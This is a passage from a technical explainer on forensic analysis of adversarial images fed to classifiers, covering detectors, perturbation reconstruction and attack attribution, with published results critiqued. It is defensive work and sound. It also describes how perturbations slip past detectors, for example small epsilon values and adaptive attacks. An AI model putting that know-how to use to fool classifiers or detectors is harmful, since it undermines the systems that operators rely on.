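The joint attack always did better, but only by 0.04 to 0.06 on ImageNet. Plain universal perturbations already left much of each map unchanged, so a defence that relied on visible changes in the map would have been weak even without the joint attack.

An attacker who wants to control the explanation map has to know or guess which method the investigator will use. Zhang and colleagues report that an image built to manipulate one kind of explanation often fails to manipulate another, and they recommend using several kinds together. This favours the investigator, who can choose the methods after the attack. But explanation methods also disagree about unaltered images, so the investigator can't treat a disagreement as a sign of an attack without knowing how often the same methods disagree on ordinary inputs to the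 same model. Zhang and colleagues also trained explanation networks on ADV² images, which brought the maps closer to the classifier's behaviour, but they say only that this may make the maps harder to manipulate.

### Counterfactual explanations

Instead of scoring pixels, an analyst can ask what smallest change to the input would have altered the decision. For a refused loan, the answer might be that the applicant needed a slightly higher income. This is a counterfactual explanation, and finding one means solving

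$$\min_{x'}\; \|x' - x\| \qquad \text{such that the model assigns } x' \text{ to another class}$$

This is almost exactly the problem Szegedy's group solved when they discovered adversarial examples. The two searches differ more in purpose than in method. An attacker wants a change that people will overlook and an analyst wants one they will understand, but the formula doesn't distinguish between these kinds of change.

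For example, the closest image to the correctly identified 3 that the 784-pixel classifier rejects is the FGSM example at the smallest limit that causes a rejection, because all the weights are equally large. If the signs of the weights form no visible pattern, the explanation for a correct decision on an untouched image looks like faint noise.

In the tunnel case, the closest picture that the model labels "tanker" would probably look identical to the one in the log, whatever caused the original error. It would not be the attacker's starting picture, because the search stops at the first point across the boundary and has no information about where the attacker began.

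Counting changed pixels instead of measuring their total change does not necessarily improve counterfactual explanations. In the 784-pixel classifier, flipping a pixel between black and white can lower the logit by 0.05, so it takes 41 suitable pixels to change the answer. Any such set will do, so the choice between these explanations is arbitrary. Counterfactuals work better for loans because an application has few features and each one means something to the applicant.

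Explaining a decision by the smallest change that would alter it works better when the model is robust. For Tanay and Griffin's artificial images, that change turned half of the picture grey, which anyone could see and understand. Adversarial training moves a network some way towards this, because many invisible changes that would otherwise have switched the class no longer do so.

For an ordinary network, the analyst can restrict the search to realistic pictures, for example by using a generative model to produce the candidates. The result might show a tanker gradually acquiring windows, which is far easier to understand than noise. But the change shown is no longer the smallest one, and the generative model may have added the windows because buses in its own training pictures had them. The analyst would still need to add the windows to real photographs of tankers and check whether the classifier's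 output changes.

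## Detecting a perturbed input and identifying its source

Attribution maps and counterfactuals start from the logged picture and don't show whether anyone altered it. An investigator who suspects tampering can test the picture for signs of a perturbation and, if there are any, try to identify the attack and model used to create it.

### The trace that FGSM leaves

Before clipping, FGSM changes every component that has a non-zero gradient by exactly $\epsilon$. The perturbation therefore consists almost entirely of two values, $\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$, which can be found by subtracting the original image from the perturbed one. If $\epsilon$ is 8 grey levels, a histogram of the differences has spikes at 8 and −8 and very little else. PGD also produces values in between, because some components change direction between steps. For example, after ten steps of one level, a component that rose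 seven times and then fell three times ends up four levels higher.

The pattern can be visible even without the original image for comparison. The background of an MNIST digit is pure black. After FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.25$, about half of the background pixels are still 0, because clipping cancelled a downward step, and the rest are exactly 0.25, which is a background that no pen or scanner produces.

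Photographs hide the pattern better, since neighbouring pixels already differ a little. Suppose that the difference between neighbours in a smooth patch of road has a standard deviation of 3 grey levels. If FGSM moves each pixel up or down independently, the standard deviation becomes

$$\sqrt{3^2 + 2\epsilon^2}$$

That is 11.7 levels for $\epsilon = 8$, which is easy to notice, but only 3.3 for $\epsilon = 1$.

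This regularity makes FGSM easy to detect but a poor attack to train a detector on. A detector trained only on FGSM examples can succeed by detecting strong, even noise, much as Kurakin and colleagues' network learned to infer the label from the perturbation. No perturbation within the same max-norm limit can have a larger Euclidean norm than an unclipped FGSM step. Attacks that make smaller or patchier changes may lack the noise the detector relies on.

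### What detectors measure

Input squeezing runs the classifier twice, on the picture as received and on a simplified copy with fewer grey levels or some smoothing. The detector flags the picture if the two lists of probabilities differ too much:

$$\|p(x') - p(\mathrm{squeeze}(x'))\|_1 > \text{threshold}$$

If a two-class model gives the tanker picture a 97% probability of "bus" before smoothing and 10% after, the difference is 1.74 out of a possible 2. The investigator needs the right version of the model and its probabilities, but not its gradients. Squeezing should work best on small perturbations, which simplification removes most easily, whereas the neighbour test above works best on large ones. Squeezing also raises false alarms, because simplification changes the model's answer for some unaltered pictures.

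Other detectors look for unusual activations inside the network, so they need access to the model. In *Sitatapatra*, Shumailov, Gao and colleagues (2019) trained networks with a penalty that kept certain internal values below a limit on clean images. The detector flags any input that pushes one of these values over the limit. They tuned it to flag fewer than 1% of clean images.

They then attacked an 18-layer ResNet with FGSM examples generated from another network of the same design. At $\epsilon = 0.02$, or about 5 grey levels, the attack cut the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.6% to 59.4%, but the detector flagged only about 1% of the images. At $\epsilon = 0.15$ it flagged 93%. The detector therefore missed nearly all of the smaller perturbations, which a person would also find harder to see, and its detection rate means little unless the perturbation limit is also given.

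A third approach compares each query with earlier ones. The software stores a compact description of recent inputs and flags a new input if it closely resembles many of them. The operator needs only the saved inputs and a way to link them to an account, but this approach cannot catch a transfer attack. It would also need careful tuning at the tunnel, where a fixed camera takes similar pictures all day.

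### NeuroTrace

In *NeuroTrace*, Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues (2026) try to detect attacks from a record of the network's whole calculation. They argue that most earlier detectors examine one layer at a time, and that detectors trained on particular attacks may work poorly on other attacks.

One detection method builds a graph of the network for each input. Each node is a channel in a convolutional layer or a single unit in a fully connected layer, and it stores the mean, size and sparsity of the activations there. A link joins two nodes if one feeds into the other, and it records the strength of the corresponding weights. The method removes nodes with very weak activations, so different inputs can produce different graphs. For a 20-layer ResNet, the average graph has 2,330 nodes and about 109,000 links. A second neural network, designed to process graphs, then uses each graph to classify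 the input as clean or attacked.

The experiments covered six attacks on CIFAR-10. FGSM, PGD and APGD-DLR (a component of AutoAttack) use the model's gradients. The other three are Square Attack, SPSA (which estimates gradients from queries) and SIT (a transfer attack). For the last column of the table, the detector was trained only on the three attacks from the other group.

| Attack | Accuracy, trained on the same attack | Attacks caught at a 1% false-alarm rate | Accuracy, trained on the other group |
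|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.8% | 91.0% | 100% |
| PGD | 97.8% | 90.5% | 96.7% |
| APGD-DLR | 97.5% | 89.0% | 100% |
| Square Attack | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| SPSA | 98.5% | 97.0% | 98.3% |
| SIT | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.3% |

The last column is the most encouraging because it suggests that the detector learned something the attacks have in common. But the percentages are consistent with a test on only 60 images, 30 attacked and 30 clean. With so few clean images, a detector that raised no false alarms in the test could still have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10%. The small sample may also explain why detectors not trained on FGSM detected it better than one that was.

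The perturbations were also large enough for a person to see easily. The limit was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than nine times the usual 8/255. Because the test compared attacked images only with clean ones, it doesn't show whether the detector recognised attacks or just heavy noise. A control with random changes of the same size would help settle this.

Ben Hmida and colleagues also report that NeuroTrace scores 99.75% on PGD, compared with 90.09% for CIGA, an earlier graph-based detector. NeuroTrace has an advantage in this comparison because it learns from examples of attacks, while CIGA learns only from clean inputs. They did not test attackers who try to fool both the classifier and the detector, and they call such testing a crucial next step.

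In the paper's text, a graph for the ResNet takes 0.5 to 2 megabytes and 15 to 25 milliseconds, but in its table of measurements, it takes 5.3 megabytes and 16 to 21 seconds. If the table is right, each graph takes about 1,700 times as much space as the CIFAR-10 image it describes. Ben Hmida and colleagues suggest archiving graphs as evidence, but an operator who keeps the exact input and the model can build the graph later, when someone questions the decision.

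### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022), Florian Tramèr proved that a detector that works against every perturbation up to $\epsilon$ could be turned into a classifier that resists every perturbation up to $\epsilon/2$. This suggests that detection is not much easier than classification, even though a detector can reject a picture without working out what it shows.

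Suppose that a classifier labels a clean image $x$ correctly and its detector accepts $x$. Suppose also that, for every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either the detector rejects it or the classifier labels it correctly. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Take the possibly altered image $x'$.
2. Search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $x'$ for one that the detector accepts.
3. Output the original classifier's label for that image.

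If the attacker moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$, the search can always succeed, because $x$ itself is within range and the detector accepts it. If the search finds a different image, that image is at most $\epsilon/2$ from $x'$ and therefore at most $\epsilon$ from $x$, and since the detector accepted it, its label must be correct.

The search would take far too long to run, so the proof does not provide a practical classifier, but it can be used to check claims about detectors. A detector that withstood every attack at 16/255 would imply a classifier that withstands every attack at 8/255, but the CIFAR-10 networks trained with many-step PGD in Pan and Yao's benchmark had only about 50% accuracy under attack at that limit. By the same argument, if NeuroTrace's results at 0.3 held for every perturbation, they would imply a nearly perfect classifier at 0.15, almost five times the usual limit.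 It is much more likely that some perturbations would get past NeuroTrace.

Many detectors have failed against attackers who knew how they worked, as Shan, Ding and colleagues recount in *Post-breach Recovery* (2022).

An investigator is in a better position than the theorem might suggest, because the theorem concerns the worst perturbation within the limit and the investigator has to recognise only the one the attacker used. The attacker also had to finish the picture before the investigation began, and so could not plan for a detector built afterwards.

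### Reconstructing the original picture

A detector can flag an altered image without identifying what the attacker changed. In *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022) trained a network to estimate the original image from the altered one. Subtracting this estimate from the altered image gives an estimate of the perturbation.

Ordinary noise removal was not enough. A network trained only to bring the pixels close to the original produced images that the classifier labelled like the originals just 42.8% of the time. Gong and colleagues therefore added two terms to the training loss. If $D$ is the repairing network, $f$ is a known classifier, and $\hat\eta = x' - D(x')$ is the estimated perturbation, training minimises

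$$\|D(x') - x\|_1 + \lambda\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f(D(x')),\, f(x)\big) + \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x+\hat\eta),\, f(x')\big)\Big]$$

where CE is the cross-entropy between two sets of predictions. The first new term rewards a repaired image that the classifier treats like the original. The second rewards an estimated perturbation that, when added to the original, causes the same error as the real one.

The repairing network was trained on FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner examples built using five ImageNet classifiers. The table shows how often it achieved each aim. The feature attack makes an image's internal features resemble another image's, and the adaptive attack uses PGD with full knowledge of the repairing network.

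| Attack | Repaired image gets the original label | Estimated perturbation causes the same error |
|---|---|---|
| The three attacks used in training | 85.7% | 80.4% |
| AutoAttack | 94.6% | 88.4% |
| Feature attack | 93.3% | 63.5% |
| Adaptive attack | 36.3% | 57.1% |

The network often restores an image's original label without fully restoring the image. In a separate test on PGD examples, the altered images had an average Euclidean distance of 20.6 from their originals, and the repaired images were still 11.7 away, but the classifier gave the repaired images their original labels 83% of the time. In the tunnel case, a repaired picture might get the label "tanker" without showing exactly which pixels the attacker had changed.

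In the same test, running a targeted attack back towards the correct class was an unreliable way to recover the perturbation. With a limit of 20/255, ten PGD steps restored the label in 96% of cases but moved the images even further from their originals, to an average distance of 27.6. The resulting estimates of the perturbation reproduced the original error only 6% of the time.

Gong and colleagues also fed the network a mixture of attacked, noisy and clean images, and overall accuracy rose from 63% to 89%. That is useful when nobody knows whether a picture is an adversarial example. For the tanker, however, an investigator would need to know how often the network also corrects ordinary errors. If it often does, a corrected label is weak evidence of an attack. (Gong and colleagues suggest comparing attribution maps before and after the repair as a further test.)

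### Naming the attack

In *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, Nicholson and Emanuele (2023) tested whether an attack can be identified from the perturbation it produces. They attacked one ResNet-50 with FGSM, two versions of PGD and Square Attack, each at four perturbation limits, and with a printed-style patch. They then trained another ResNet-50 to sort the successful examples into 17 classes, one for each combination of attack and limit and one for the patch.

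When given the true perturbation, the classifier identified its source correctly 99.4% of the time. When given only the altered image, its average accuracy was 54.84% and varied widely between training runs. Both are well above the 6% expected from guessing, but an investigator will usually have only the altered image.

Nicholson and Emanuele narrowed the gap by using JPEG compression to estimate the perturbation:

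$$\hat\eta = x' - \mathrm{JPEG}(x')$$

JPEG compression removes part of the perturbation, so the difference between an input and its compressed copy contains some of what the attacker added, along with fine detail from the picture itself. A network trained on these differences was right 85.05% of the time, compared with 55.39% for compressed sensing, a more elaborate reconstruction method. The JPEG method depends on having the exact input, because a log that keeps only a compressed copy has already lost part of what the method measures.

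Most errors involved small perturbations. When Nicholson and Emanuele added four closely spaced limits for one version of PGD, accuracy with the JPEG estimate fell to 72.11%, while accuracy with the true perturbation was still 97.18%. Identifying the attack is therefore easier than working out its exact settings.

The network also has to choose one of the 17 classes it knows, even when given a picture altered by a new attack, or an ordinary error. The experiments did not include unknown attacks or attackers who disguise their method. Before using such a result, an investigator would need separate evidence that the picture was an adversarial example and that the list of candidate attacks was complete.

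### Inferring the model behind the attack

A perturbation also depends on the model whose gradients the attacker used. In *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to infer that model's properties from the adversarial example alone. In a transfer attack, that model is the surrogate, not the model that made the wrong decision.

The attacks targeted 135 image classifiers that differed in architecture, filter size, activation function and share of weights set to zero. A small network then learned to predict these properties. The table shows its average accuracy on CIFAR-10 examples built on variants of a nine-layer ResNet. Filter size, activation function and share of zero weights each had three possible values, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. FGSM, PGD and Square Attack had a perturbation limit of 8/255.

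| Attack | From the altered image | From an estimated perturbation | From the true perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 78.8% | 94.2% | 96.9% |
| PGD | 66.6% | 83.2% | 95.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 35.4% | 64.5% | 96.7% |
| Square Attack | 38.9% | 44.1% | 44.4% |

FGSM images are the easiest to trace to their source when the investigator has only the altered image, probably because FGSM changes each pixel value by the maximum allowed amount, in the direction given by the sign of the model's gradient. Raising that maximum from 4/255 to 16/255 increased the accuracy of source identification on FGSM images from 60% to 90%. A Carlini–Wagner perturbation contains nearly as much information about its source, but it is so small that it is hard to separate from the image. A Square Attack perturbation contains little information about its source, even when the investigator has the exact perturbation,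 because the attack's random search depends so little on the model.

The method worked much worse on attacks missing from its training data. It transferred best between similar attacks, such as from PGD with a max-norm limit to FGSM. Training on four attacks together helped with most others, but not with Square Attack.

Yao and colleagues also found that the examples that transferred most easily between two models were the hardest to trace to their source. Models that differed only in how many weights were zero had similar gradients, so their attacks transferred well and looked alike. This limits the method where it would be most useful, because an attacker without access to the tunnel's model would look for a surrogate whose examples transfer to it, and the resulting picture might fit both models equally well.

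Even correctly identifying the type of surrogate model would not reveal who used it. If the surrogate is a published network, anyone could have downloaded it.

### Tracing an image to a leaked version

Developers can make tracing easier by giving each customer a different version of the classifier. If every copy is identical, an attacker who obtains one can attack them all, and the perturbed image won't show which copy they used. Sitatapatra trains each copy with a different secret key. The key sets the limit on internal values that the copy's detector checks, for example by requiring that $2a^2 + 3a + 5$ stay below 6 for every activation $a$. Networks trained with different keys have different gradients.

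Shumailov and colleagues built adversarial examples on networks with four different keys and trained a classifier on 5,000 of them to recognise the key. On 10,000 new examples, it identified the key correctly 72% of the time for FGSM and 40% for a mixture of FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner attacks, compared with about 25% for guessing. It mostly confused two keys that differed in a single coefficient. For the other two keys, which were more distinctive, it correctly identified about 90% of the FGSM examples.

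More customers would require more keys, which would be harder to keep distinct. Training a separate network for every cheap device would also cost too much, so Shumailov and colleagues suggest a few dozen families for the mass market and separate keys for customers such as banks.

Shan and colleagues' system, Neo, deals with repeated leaks of a classifier from one server. The owner trains several versions of the classifier, adding different synthetic images to the training data for each. After a leak, the owner replaces the leaked version with a new one and adds a filter that compares an input's loss on the two versions. An adversarial image built on the leaked version overfits to it, so the difference in loss is larger than for an ordinary image.

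Shan and colleagues report that Neo could recover from 7 to 10 successive leaks before attacks on the next version succeeded too often. Attackers who knew about the filtering typically reduced this number by less than one. Neo is meant to block attacks, but which filter responds is also evidence of which leaked version the attacker used. That evidence would be less clear if the attacker had combined several versions.

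In *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024) choose the synthetic data by search instead of at random, so that attacks built on all the earlier versions together transfer poorly to the next one. They report much greater robustness than Neo achieves with or without its filter. If Yao and colleagues' finding about transfer also applies here, these more distinct versions should be easier to tell apart after an attack.

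In the tunnel case, a match with a leaked version could lead investigators to a particular server or stolen device. But both systems must be in place before the attack, and Neo also requires the owner to notice the leak.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose an investigator runs a detector on 10,100 wrong decisions, of which 10,000 are ordinary errors and 100 are attacks. The detector flags 5% of the ordinary errors and 90% of the attacks. That gives 500 false alarms and 90 correct ones:

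$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{90}{90 + 500} = 15\%$$

The detector catches nearly every attack, but 85% of the 590 decisions it flags are ordinary errors. If it flagged only 1% of ordinary errors, it would flag 190 decisions in total, and 47% of them would be attacks.

The detector leaves 9,500 ordinary errors and 10 attacks unflagged, so the absence of a flag also lowers the chance that an error came from an attack, from about 1% to 0.1%. This assumes that the attackers did not design their pictures to avoid the detector.

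A detector's published false-alarm rate may understate how often it wrongly flags the images an investigator examines. Researchers usually measure this rate on ordinary test images, most of which the model classifies correctly. An investigator starts with images the model got wrong, which are more likely to be unusual or close to a decision boundary. The relevant rate is therefore the share of misclassified images known to be unperturbed that the detector flags.

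The probability of an attack after an alarm also depends on the other evidence. This detector is 18 times as likely to flag an attack as an ordinary error, so an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 18. Odds of 1 to 100 become 18 to 100, which is the 15% probability given above. If signs of a break-in at the tunnel had already raised the probability of an attack to one in four, the same alarm would raise it to 86%.

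A second detector would help most if its mistakes were independent of the first detector's. If it also had the same error rates, both detectors would flag 25 ordinary errors and 81 attacks, so 76% of the pictures flagged twice would be attacks. But a blurred or noisy picture could easily trigger both detectors, and the second alarm would then add much less evidence of an attack.

### How often attacks occur

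The figure of 100 attacks among 10,100 errors is only an illustration. Apruzzese and colleagues argued in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022) that real attackers of machine-learning systems mostly use simple tactics. If that is still true, gradient-sign attacks are a small share of deliberate attacks and an even smaller share of all errors. Ding and colleagues write that people frequently attack online platforms' image classifiers in order to post prohibited pictures, but they don't say how often these attacks use gradients.

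Incident reports may undercount attacks that people cannot see. An operator who finds an ordinary-looking picture with a wrong label has little reason to report an attack and may not have kept the evidence needed to check for one.

In principle, an operator could estimate the number of attacks from a detector's alarms. If $r$ is the share of errors it flags, $a$ the share of ordinary errors it flags and $b$ the share of attacks it flags, the share of errors that are attacks is

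$$\frac{r - a}{b - a}$$

With 590 flags among 10,100 errors, $r$ is 5.84%, and the formula correctly gives 100 attacks. But when attacks are rare, the estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 5.5% instead of 5%, the formula would give only about 41 attacks for the same 590 flags, and at 5.84% it would give none.
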